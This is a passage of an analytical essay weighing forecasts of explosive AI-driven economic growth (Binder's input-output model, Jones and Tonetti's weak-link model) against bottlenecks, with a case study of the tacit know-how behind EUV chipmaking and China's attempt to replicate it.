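All these rates apply to an economy that already produces the right mix of goods, but today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of US output to about 17%, and primary metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. The machines that make other machines would therefore be in short supply at the start.

How soon total output doubles depends heavily on the automated sector's initial size. If that sector starts at one-sixteenth the size of the existing economy and doubles every year, while the existing economy stays the same size, the two are equal after four years. Total output has roughly doubled by then. The next doubling of the total takes about 19 months, because the automated sector now makes up half of it.

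Binder's transition model works through this industry by industry, using a simpler, 71-sector version of the tables. At each moment, an imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's output to invest and where. Each industry needs supplies from others to expand, so the planner can't build power stations faster than the construction and machinery industries allow. In the basic version, people keep consuming as much as they do today, which leaves less for investment early on.

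Industries grow at different speeds in this model. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start so small that a modest shift of resources expands them a lot. Electricity takes the longest of the industries that matter for growth, at about four years for the first doubling and two for the second. It is already a large part of the economy, so there is less unused potential to redirect towards it, and each extra unit of power requires a lot of expensive equipment. In Binder's results, utilities would take 2.4 years to double with emergency hours and instant building, or about four years with realistic building times. If people saved only 30% of income and building delays averaged a year, doubling would take nearly seven years.

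For comparison, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* gives two historical records. South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13% a year at the peak of its boom, and China's electricity production grew by about 14% a year between 2004 and 2007. At either rate, doubling takes a little over five years. Binder's first doubling of electricity would therefore be only somewhat faster than China's growth with human workers. His second would be more than twice as fast as China's, and a whole economy doubling every year would be far outside historical experience.

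Unlike real investors, the model's planner knows every industry's future needs and never builds the wrong factory. The model also assumes that AI and robots can do all the work from the first day. But the economy might already have shifted towards machinery and power generation before AI reached that level. Binder expects a confusing start, in which investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers and the prices of physical goods rise. Even so, in his model tens of millions of robots are at work within a few years.

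### What industry averages can hide

The most serious weakness of the calculation may be that an input-output table adds up dollars and so treats everything within a category as interchangeable. A dollar spent on a simple cleaning tank counts the same as a dollar spent on the most complicated machine in a chip factory. Binder's method can show that raising the cost of a small industry hardly affects growth, but not what happens when buyers need one particular machine and its only maker can't produce more.

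Suppose a machine accounts for 0.1% of industrial spending. If its price rises tenfold, total costs go up by less than 1%. But if its maker needs three years to double production, output of the goods that depend on it can't double faster unless engineers find a way to use fewer of the machines or a different kind. EUV lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, are an obvious candidate for such a bottleneck because only the Dutch company ASML sells them commercially.

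Trade makes this problem worse. The calculation treats the United States as a closed economy, so it counts a specialised lens that an American factory imported as something the American industry in the same category could have made. Similar results for other rich countries do little to resolve this, because those countries also import what they can't make.

Readers of the series raised chips as a likely bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that producers could compensate for long lead times by starting more production earlier. He also conceded that he hadn't investigated chips in detail and might have missed a problem by counting them within a larger category. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he says robots and silicon chips could plausibly constrain growth more than energy or raw materials, but are harder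 to reason about from first principles. The fastest growth might be possible with older kinds of chip, which don't need EUV, although the most capable AI runs on the newest.

The tables describe factories that were already working in 2017, with experienced staff and suppliers who had learned to make the right parts. A new factory with identical machines may produce much less at first. AGI would bring plenty of general ability, but not necessarily knowledge of why one production line keeps making faulty parts. Binder sees the use of 2017 methods as conservative because they predate any redesign for robots, and he is probably right for simple equipment.

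The third part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* addresses some of this by adding a start-up period for 19 industries, including chipmaking. Binder accepts that some steps have a minimum duration, such as letting concrete set or raising the share of working chips a new factory produces. But he assumes that AI could cut start-up periods to about a third, a figure closer to a judgement than a measurement.

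Binder also leaves out waiting lists. A large power transformer may take years to arrive, but its maker needs only about three months to build it, so he counts three months. This is reasonable if transformer makers are expanding along with everyone else, but less so at the beginning, when orders arrive before the makers have built new plants. Early growth would probably be slower than his model predicts wherever backlogs are common.

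### Whether robots could do the work

The argument so far assumes robots that can replace factory and construction workers, which don't exist yet. Binder notes that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models can also give high-level instructions to robot arms and drones, but building and maintaining a chemical plant is much harder than any of these tasks.

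He argues that the missing piece is control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. People began handling radioactive material with remote-controlled machines in the late 1940s, and later used such machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. These examples show that machines can do skilled work when they are controlled well. They are weaker evidence of speed and reliability, because people used remote control mainly where nobody could safely or easily be present, and could accept slow work there.

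Some humanoid robots are already fairly cheap, though prices vary widely. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. Others cost far more. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts current humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars because manufacturers make so few. Binder expects mass production to cut the cost to tens of thousands, since the parts resemble those in cars.

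His central case is a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour. Working nearly all the time, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. If it worked at half the speed of a person and spent half its time under repair, it would still pay for itself in five or six months. The economy as a whole doubles much more slowly because buildings, power stations and machine tools have to multiply as well as robots.

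He claims in his essay that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computer chips wouldn't significantly affect growth, but the tables in the series, which he revised in May 2026, suggest it would. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing, the doubling time at emergency hours rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years, before any allowance for construction delays. An economy that doubled every 18 months would still be extraordinary.

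Some tasks might be impossible to automate. Binder argues that the people freed from other work could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This argument works for tasks that most people can learn quickly. If the remaining task is repairing a rare machine and only a few hundred people know how, millions of former office workers won't be much help for some time. Binder expects engineers to automate the last tasks before production reaches the twentyfold limit, whereas weak-link models such as Jones and Tonetti's give much more weight to the tasks that improve slowly.

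The calculation therefore estimates what would happen if AI and robots could do nearly all physical work. Grilo (2026) makes a similar criticism in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, writing that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. Binder's partial answer is that adopting the technology a few years late would postpone the growth without preventing it. But a delay of several years would matter for forecasts of medical progress within a decade.

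### Ores, oil and electricity

Running out of metal is a fairly weak objection because mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive ore would add little to total costs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital for each tonne of metal, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. Together, these increases would lower the maximum growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Scarce metals with a single main supplier are harder to judge from such averages.

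Oil is a bigger problem. People have already extracted roughly half of the recoverable supply, and building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the rest. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. Binder therefore also models an economy that runs on electricity from other sources. At emergency hours, it would double in about a year and a half with solar panels and four hours of battery storage at projected 2030 costs, or in about 1.4 years with nuclear power. At today's costs, he expects a doubling time closer to two years than one.

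Even the 2030 figures look optimistic, because four hours of storage wouldn't power a grid through the night and the figures leave out construction delays, which would be especially long for nuclear plants. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, solar power stations take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace themselves and everything used to make them, far longer than any other industry in the comparison. Binder thinks engineers could shorten this greatly by making thin panels that last one year instead of 25. He estimates that a system with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines could generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days, and that the grid and the factories that supply it could double in a few weeks. The design relies on perovskite tandem solar cells, which manufacturers don't yet produce on a large scale.

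## The case that the slowest steps will set the pace

Binder's economy can double every year or so because each industry expands along with its suppliers, and because engineers and freed workers fill the remaining gaps. Many economists think those gaps matter far more than this implies. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, cars, antibiotics and computers, and none of these inventions seems to have changed the long-run rate. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to an essay by the Stanford economist Charles Jones discussed in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), but the person using it isn't 100 million times as productive.

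Jones attributes this to weak links, the necessary steps that improve slowly and hold back the whole. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because its rubber seals had gone brittle in the cold, no matter how good its other parts were. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti built a model of economic growth around this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). They warn that the work is preliminary, and several of their results changed between January and March 2026. The figures below come from the March version except where a later source updates them.

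### When some tasks become unlimited

In the model, an economy's output depends on many tasks. People or machines can do each one, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Automation means switching a task from people to machines.

A lot depends on the elasticity of substitution, e, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If e is 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, as wheels and frames do in bicycles, and extra wheels are useless without extra frames. If e is 1 or more, an unlimited amount of one task is enough for unlimited output. Jones and Tonetti assume a value between 0 and 1, so extra work on one task raises output, but only up to a ceiling.

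To find the ceiling, put the tasks into two groups. U is the amount of work done on tasks that AI makes unlimited, R is the amount done on the rest, and a and b are constants for how much each group matters. Total output Y is then:

Y^(−q) = a × U^(−q) + b × R^(−q), where q = (1 − e)/e

When e is below 1, q is positive, so U^(−q) shrinks towards zero as U grows. Only the second term remains, and R alone determines output. In a competitive economy, the second term's original share of the total equals the share of spending that went to the remaining tasks. If s is the share that went to the tasks that are now unlimited, output rises by this factor:

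new output / old output = (1 − s)^(−e/(1 − e))

| Share of costs that becomes unlimited | e = 0.25 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| One third | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.26 | 1.35 | 2 | 3 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 3.6 | 20 | 108 |

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make the country at most a few per cent richer. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all the work people could do at a computer makes up roughly a third of the economy. With their elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, making all of that work free and unlimited would raise output by 19% (their paper gives 18%). Conversable Economist reports that in Jones's more recent essay, AI replaces half of all inputs and output again rises by 19%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.2. At an elasticity of 0.5, output can grow by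 a factor of at most 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of the economy that AI takes over. This is the same limit as in Amdahl's law.

The bottom row shows how much the argument depends on the elasticity. Economists estimate it from how firms shift between workers and machines as prices change. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with a preferred estimate of 0.3, and individual studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits because the estimates include the effect of firms automating new tasks, which Jones and Tonetti's elasticity excludes. Other economists who model AI and growth have chosen values between 0.5 and 0.67, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That paper uses 0.61 for tasks within AI research, with a possible range of 0 to 0.83.

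The share of US business income earned by owners of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although computing power grew enormously. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen. The fall is a good reason to think the elasticity is below 1, but it hardly helps in choosing between 0.3 and 0.6. All the estimates also come from ordinary changes in prices and technology, and nobody has seen what happens when a third of the economy's inputs become free.

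A single elasticity of substitution for the whole economy can also be badly wrong for one part of it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of lecture slides, lists ASML's chipmaking machines as an example of a weak link. Suppose a machine makes up 0.1% of all costs, its supply stays fixed, and everything else becomes unlimited. Output could still grow about 19-fold with an elasticity of 0.3, but it would only a little more than double with an elasticity of 0.1. A small item can therefore hold back a large economy, but only if engineers can find almost no way to use less of it.

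### What this implies for research

The same formula can be used to check Amodei's forecast that discoveries in biology will come ten times as often. Suppose AI makes the thinking in biomedical research unlimited while laboratories and trials stay as they are. Results would rise tenfold only if thinking accounted for 90% of the cost of research at an elasticity of 0.5, or about 99.5% at 0.3. Neither share looks plausible for drug development, where companies spend heavily on laboratories, manufacturing and trials. If thinking were half the cost, results would double at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by about a third at 0.3.

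However, laboratories could also expand. Doubling all the physical work would double the results again. At an elasticity of 0.3, with thinking making up half the cost, a tenfold gain would require a little over seven times as much laboratory and trial capacity. That is a lot to build, but a country that expected cures for major diseases might pay for it. Amodei would add that clever scientists find ways to replace experiments, which would mean the elasticity is higher in biology than in the rest of the economy. He may be right about fields that already have plenty of data, as AlphaFold suggests.

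Output is also a poor measure of medical progress. A cheap pill that prevented Alzheimer's disease might add little to GDP and still be worth more to most people than a few years of faster growth. Conversable Economist similarly suggests that better health could matter more than AI's effect on the economy.

### Moving workers to the tasks that remain

Binder claims that production could grow twentyfold with people still doing one task in 20, whereas the formula above gives a factor of only 2.7 when tasks that account for 95% of costs become unlimited and the elasticity is 0.25. The answers differ mainly because the formula holds work on the remaining tasks fixed, while Binder assumes that everybody moves onto them.

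For example, suppose workers initially divide their time evenly among 20 tasks and are equally good at all of them. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks and can do them without limit. If all the freed workers move to the last task, it gets 20 times as many workers, and output rises by 20 times the factor in the formula.

| Workers on the remaining task | e close to 0 | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
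| Same number as before | 1 | 2.7 | 20 |
| Twice as many | 2 | 5.4 | 40 |
| All the freed workers | 20 | 54 | 400 |

Binder's twentyfold is the lowest figure in the bottom row, so he is being cautious if people can switch tasks. Jones and Tonetti don't dispute the mechanism. They use the fixed version only as a preliminary exercise, and in their full simulations people concentrate on fewer tasks as machines take over the others. They disagree with Binder much more about timing. An economy that doubled every year would grow twentyfold in a little over four years, whereas even the faster of their two scenarios takes decades.

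The kind of task that remains also matters. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people might keep for several decades, such as calming a confused patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten class or rewiring an old building. Of these, only the electrical work seems likely to hold up the construction of factories, and plenty of people could learn it in a few years. If the missing input is an ore, an EUV machine or six months of dosing animals, the problem is more serious than a shortage of workers, because former office workers can't supply more of it. The top row then applies until somebody expands the supply or finds another method.

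### What American history suggests

Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on US data, mostly from 1950 to 2023. Official statistics show how much output, labour and capital each industry had, but not which tasks machines were doing, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in several industries and estimate what share of them firms had automated at different dates.

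By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, compared with about 4% in computer manufacturing. Jones and Tonetti infer that, across private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

They then ask what would have happened if firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them new tasks. They conclude that 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Improving machines that do a fixed set of tasks soon stops helping much, because the tasks people still do limit total output. Most past growth came from automating more of those tasks.

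This is useful evidence that weak links matter, but the numbers are sensitive to assumptions. If firms automated tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In a disclaimer in the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the key "weak link" in their results. That version found that essentially all productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared without automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half. The share depends on the definition and assumptions used.

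### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas that make machines better. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat AI as the latest kind of machine, with no special properties.

The first simulation assumes that machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%. Whether machines will ever be able to do every task makes little difference for the next 75 years, but an enormous difference after that. Growth explodes if machines can eventually do everything. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their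 work.

In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Income can't actually be infinite, so at that point the equations no longer describe anything realistic. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between.

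The fast case has since become faster. In slides from May 2026, Jones calls it "Moore's Law Everywhere" and shows growth reaching 13%, while the slow case has barely changed. The blog Bayesian Investor, which discusses a later version of the paper, dates the 13% to 2040. At that rate the economy would double in five to six years. That would be extraordinary for a rich country but still several times slower than Binder's forecast.

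A single number, Φ, summarises how strongly growth feeds on itself in the model. When Φ is below 1, growth in income per person eventually settles at:

g = Φ × n/(1 − Φ)

Here n is the population growth rate, which the model sets at 1% a year. The slow case has a Φ of 0.95, so growth would reach 19% a year, but only in the very distant future. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and anything above 1 gives an explosion. A modest error in the automation rate could therefore determine whether the model's economy eventually explodes, but it would have much less effect on the next few decades. In January, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and found a Φ of 1.4, well above 1, yet they calculated that infinite income was 178 years away.

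According to Jones, the delay occurs because growth speeds up substantially only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Until then, each newly automated task makes the economy a little richer, but the remaining tasks hold it back.

### Thinking is cheaper to automate than handling things

Marc Bara, who teaches at the Esade business school in Barcelona, treats physical work separately in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), which Jones and Tonetti's forecasts don't do. He starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI can do any human task given enough computing power, so wages become a vanishing share of income. Bara adds Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are hard for machines and mathematics is relatively easy, the reverse of what most people find.

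In his model, the computing power needed to replace an hour of human work depends on the task. People keep doing an essential physical task if replacing them would take more computing than the economy will ever have, or if no amount would be enough. In his worked example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. If computing grows by 22% a year, AI takes over the cognitive half of the economy after 11.5 years and the physical half after about 92.

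The gap of 80 years depends heavily on these inputs. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing for running AI has recently grown by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, the example gives about two and a half years for cognitive work and 20 for physical work. The starting point is also doubtful, because Bara's introduction gives the world's AI computing capacity as 10^22 operations a second, while his example uses 10^22 a year. The dates are therefore useful only as an illustration.

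His example also uses an elasticity of 1, so output has no ceiling. While people still do all the physical work, output grows half as fast as computing power, or about 10% a year. With an elasticity of 0.3, even unlimited cognitive work would raise output by only about 35% until physical work improved. Bara's version explains why physical tasks might come last, but the weak-link argument still depends on a low elasticity to show that they would hold growth back.

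Binder would question the ten-million-fold gap, because he expects AI to solve robot control fairly soon. Bara's model also leaves out steps that take a fixed time no matter who performs them.

### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links exist but doubt that firms will automate them as slowly as in the past. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), Dominic Coey points out that the model in the January version uses building blocks a growth economist would have known ten years ago. He thinks the last three to five years of AI progress may have changed quantities that the model treats as constants, such as how hard it is to find new ideas.

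He also objects that research in the model improves machines on all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, a firm held up by one task would assign its researchers to it. This seems right, and the March version still has no way for researchers to choose their targets. The incentive to do so is strongest when removing a single bottleneck would be worth a lot of money, as with EUV lithography. But money has been available for EUV rivals for years, so directing more research at a weak link doesn't guarantee a quick result.

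Coey suggests counting AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers firms could increase through investment. Jones and Tonetti's model partly covers this, since it already allows machines to do a whole task without people. But it fixes investment at 20% of output, whereas Binder expects an automated economy to reinvest most of what it makes. Coey adds that better machines might also help people with tasks that nobody has fully automated, as when an AI adviser helps an electrician. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out such gains, which Davidson and Hadshar expect in the first stage of their industrial explosion.

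The March version, which came out less than three weeks after Coey's essay, adds the computer-industry scenario, which had no equivalent in the January version's simulations. This scenario partly addresses the complaint about relying on ordinary history.

In the model, as long as machines' share of income stays steady, income per person grows at roughly the rate at which people improve (0.5% a year) plus x/(1 − e), where x is the share of remaining tasks that firms automate each year and e is the elasticity. With x at its historical 1.7% and an elasticity of 0.3, growth is about 3% a year, somewhat above the actual rate because the model also includes a small drag from other causes. For income per person to double every year at the same elasticity, firms would have to automate about 38% of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 1.7%. They would have to automate 29% at an elasticity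 of 0.5 and 50% at zero. The speed of automation therefore matters much more than the elasticity, provided that firms can build machines fast enough to do the work.

Bayesian Investor expects something close to this. He predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. He notes that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early for recent AI to have had much effect. As evidence of a break, he cites the steady increase in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. Those are mainly software tasks, though, and he offers much less evidence that the trend extends to physical work. Jones gives the counterexample of self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since a well-known robot race in 2005.

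According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model by Davidson and colleagues allows an explosion despite bottlenecks, as long as firms automate tasks fast enough. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's equations, which also produce an explosion once machines can do everything.

Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. That holds for the labour shortage in the model, but he expects some other weak links, such as energy supply, to remain after 2030. A low elasticity would make those just as restrictive as a shortage of people, and retraining workers would do much less to relieve them.

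## Whether AI could reproduce the know-how behind advanced chipmaking

EUV lithography is a good test of how long a supply-chain bottleneck can last, since ASML still has no competitor despite years of well-funded attempts to create one. Scientists have published most of the basic physics, but newcomers lack the skill that ASML, its suppliers and its customers have built up through practice, along with parts that only a few companies can make. How long the bottleneck lasts therefore depends largely on whether AI could work out this know-how faster than people have.

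### Why a recipe isn't enough

Making an advanced chip takes roughly a thousand steps. A fab lays thin films on a silicon wafer, prints a pattern on them, etches away the unwanted material and repeats this for dozens of layers. Engineers write a recipe for each step, with temperatures, pressures, gas flows and times. Somebody who stole all the recipes would still struggle, because small errors compound. If each of 1,000 steps works with probability r, independently of the others, the yield (the share of chips that work) is r^1000.

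| Chance that each step works | Yield after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99% |

Faults tend to cluster, and some do no harm, but a process that is nearly right can still produce almost no sellable chips. Engineers raise the yield by tracing faults to their causes, such as deposits on a chamber wall or a batch of chemicals that differs slightly from the last. Many causes are specific to one plant or even one machine, so no patent or textbook lists them. An experienced engineer may recognise a cause from the pattern of failures across a wafer without being able to explain how.

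Even chipmakers don't always know which details of their own processes matter. Intel dealt with this through a policy it named Copy Exactly, under which a new fab copied everything from an existing one that might affect the process, unless there was a very good reason to change it.

### Inside an EUV machine

Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print with light at a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, according to Kwang and Lee in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* The shorter wavelength can print finer patterns in fewer steps, but it is much harder to produce and control.

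To make the light, a generator in the machine first shoots out 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 30 micrometres across, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024). Physicists have understood since the nineteenth century how a stream of liquid breaks into drops, but keeping a tiny nozzle running for weeks without a blockage takes practice. The Chinese start-up EUVIC Optics is trying wider nozzles to avoid blockages, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), a Russian-language news report.

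One laser pulse flattens each tin droplet, and a stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. Reuters' *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West* (2025) gives the temperature as 200,000°C. Published physics explains why hot tin emits the right light and roughly how much energy each pulse needs. Engineers still have to make the laser hit every droplet in the right place, because weak or missed pulses leave part of the wafer underexposed.

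A curved mirror collects the light, but it sits so close to the plasma that tin would soon coat it. Hydrogen flowing through the chamber reacts with the tin and carries it away as a gas. The reaction is simple, but finding a flow that keeps the mirror clean for months is harder. Engineers learn to do this largely by running the source and checking where the tin went.

The machine then guides the light through a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses, because both air and glass absorb it. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects about 70% of the light. After ten reflections, 2.8% is left (0.7^10). If each mirror reflected 65%, 1.3% would be left, so a fault that small on every mirror would more than halve the light reaching the wafer. Textbooks explain how to choose the layers, but not how the German company Zeiss polishes and measures the mirrors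 to a fraction of a nanometre as part of a process that takes months.

The pattern is on a mask, which is also a mirror. One stage moves the mask and another moves the wafer, and their movements must match so closely that each new layer lines up with those below to within a nanometre or two. Engineers can calculate much of this motion in advance, but every machine vibrates and heats up a little differently, and they can measure those differences only after assembling the machine.

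Finally, the light strikes the resist, a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon at 193 nanometres, so the same amount of energy contains about a fourteenth as many photons. The number that land on any one spot varies at random, and this variation is nearly four times (√14) as large relative to the average as it is at 193 nanometres. Too few photons in one place can leave a broken line. The statistics are standard, but resist makers find good chemical formulas partly by trial and error and keep them secret.

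No company has all the know-how needed to build an EUV lithography machine. VerWey counts about 5,000 suppliers and reports that ASML makes only about 15% of the machine in-house. Someone with all of ASML's files would still not know how Zeiss polishes a mirror or how Trumpf, another German supplier, builds the laser.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took almost four decades to go from idea to product. US researchers began studying the underlying imaging method in 1981. When Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented an early image in 1986, his audience seemed not to believe him. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001. In 2008, AMD and IBM used an ASML demonstration machine to print one layer of a working test chip. ASML shipped what it described as production-ready machines in 2013, but the first electronic devices with EUV-made chips didn't go on sale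 until 2019.

The light source caused much of the delay after the prototype. Early versions of the machine that chipmakers eventually used for mass production had sources of 125 to 150 watts, still too weak for high-volume production, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019. Canon and Nikon, which had decades of experience with older lithography machines, also tried to develop EUV but gave up because of its complexity and the investment required, according to Xataka's *ASML advierte*. Their failure suggests that general skill in lithography wasn't enough, although either company might have got further if it had spent more.

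### Know-how that people copied, lost or moved

In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser, and several British laboratories tried to build their own. The sociologist Harry Collins reported in 1974 that none had succeeded using only written sources or advice from people who hadn't built one. The successful laboratories had all been in contact with people who had a working laser. Even with that contact, some laboratories had trouble.

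One obstacle was that the wire between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short. Early builders didn't know this mattered, so they had no reason to mention it. Once somebody understood the problem, they could explain it in a sentence. So some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has worked out what to write down.

Know-how can be lost when the people who have it leave, as happened with Fogbank, a classified material used in US nuclear warheads. The US government made Fogbank until 1989 and later closed the plant. In 2000, it decided to make more for refurbishing old warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The resulting problems delayed the refurbishment by about a year and added $69 million to its cost.

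Even after engineers had rebuilt the process for making Fogbank, the new material had faults. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original material had depended on an impurity that modern purification removed from one of the ingredients. The original makers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so better records of what they knew wouldn't have solved the problem. Engineers eventually made Fogbank again, but it took them most of a decade.

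Moving know-how is easier when its owner wants to help. TSMC began building a fab in Arizona in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023, it postponed production to 2025 because too few local workers had the skills to install the equipment. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan and trained American engineers there, many of them for a year or more. The New York Times reported in August 2024 that about half of TSMC's 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan.

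Production began in late 2024, ahead of the revised date. Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American operations, said in October 2024 that yields in early production were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. TSMC has a commercial interest in reporting high yields, and the process was already several years old when it moved. But if the figure is roughly right, TSMC transferred the know-how within a few years without any obvious loss, with the help of about a thousand people who had already done the work.

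### China's EUV prototype

China's attempt to build an EUV machine is the closest thing to a direct test of whether this know-how can be copied without its owner's help. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The project is secret, and Reuters relied on unnamed sources.

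The team had far more to work from than published papers. It included former ASML engineers, and Reuters' sources said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. One recruit to the wider programme, Lin Nan, had led ASML's work on light sources, and his group at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on them in 18 months. The Shenzhen team also took parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinated thousands of engineers across firms and state institutes. According to EMSNow's *China’s Chips Manhattan Project And The Semiconductor Skills Race*, the programme combined China's existing skills in lasers, plasma physics, optics, vacuum engineering and control.

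About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera at each desk records their work. Those who succeed get a bonus. The project in effect aims to recreate practised skill while recording it.

The team failed to match the size of ASML's machine and made its prototype many times larger to increase its power. Reuters' sources said the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers couldn't obtain mirrors like those ASML buys from Zeiss. This fits the idea that former employees can bring the know-how they used at ASML, but not the know-how ASML buys from other companies.

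By late 2026, the project had made little visible progress towards production. In July, Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* described the prototype as still years from production. In October, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Because the project is secretive, the team may have made more progress than these reports suggest.

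More is public about the light sources that Chinese start-ups are developing. In 2024, graduates of a Tsinghua University plasma laboratory founded Langdao Silex, which has exhibited a source that it says produces more than 15 watts and has run for over 100 hours. ASML's sources were about 17 times as powerful in 2019. The true gap is probably larger, because Langdao seems to have measured its power at the plasma, while ASML measures the power left after a mirror has collected and focused the light. Langdao did not switch the source on at the exhibition. Its staff expect to need three to five years to prepare for mass production, mainly to raise the power and keep the source stable, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026).

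EUVIC Optics also has a prototype source, which uses solid-state lasers instead of the usual carbon dioxide ones and a mirror made of many small elements. The company says the source is already good enough for finding defects in chips and developing resists. These uses could give its engineers practice and bring in income long before anyone can print chips with it. Different designs may also let newcomers avoid some problems that took ASML years to solve, though they will probably run into new ones.

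Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in November that China was still 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips because it lacked EUV machines, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), a Chinese-language report of a podcast interview. He named optics, the light source, precise control and long-term stability as the barriers. A senior figure at Zeiss also put the gap at about 15 years, according to Rahmoune's *Machine EUV* (2026). Both know the technology well, but they have reasons to reassure investors and to argue that they can safely sell older equipment to China.

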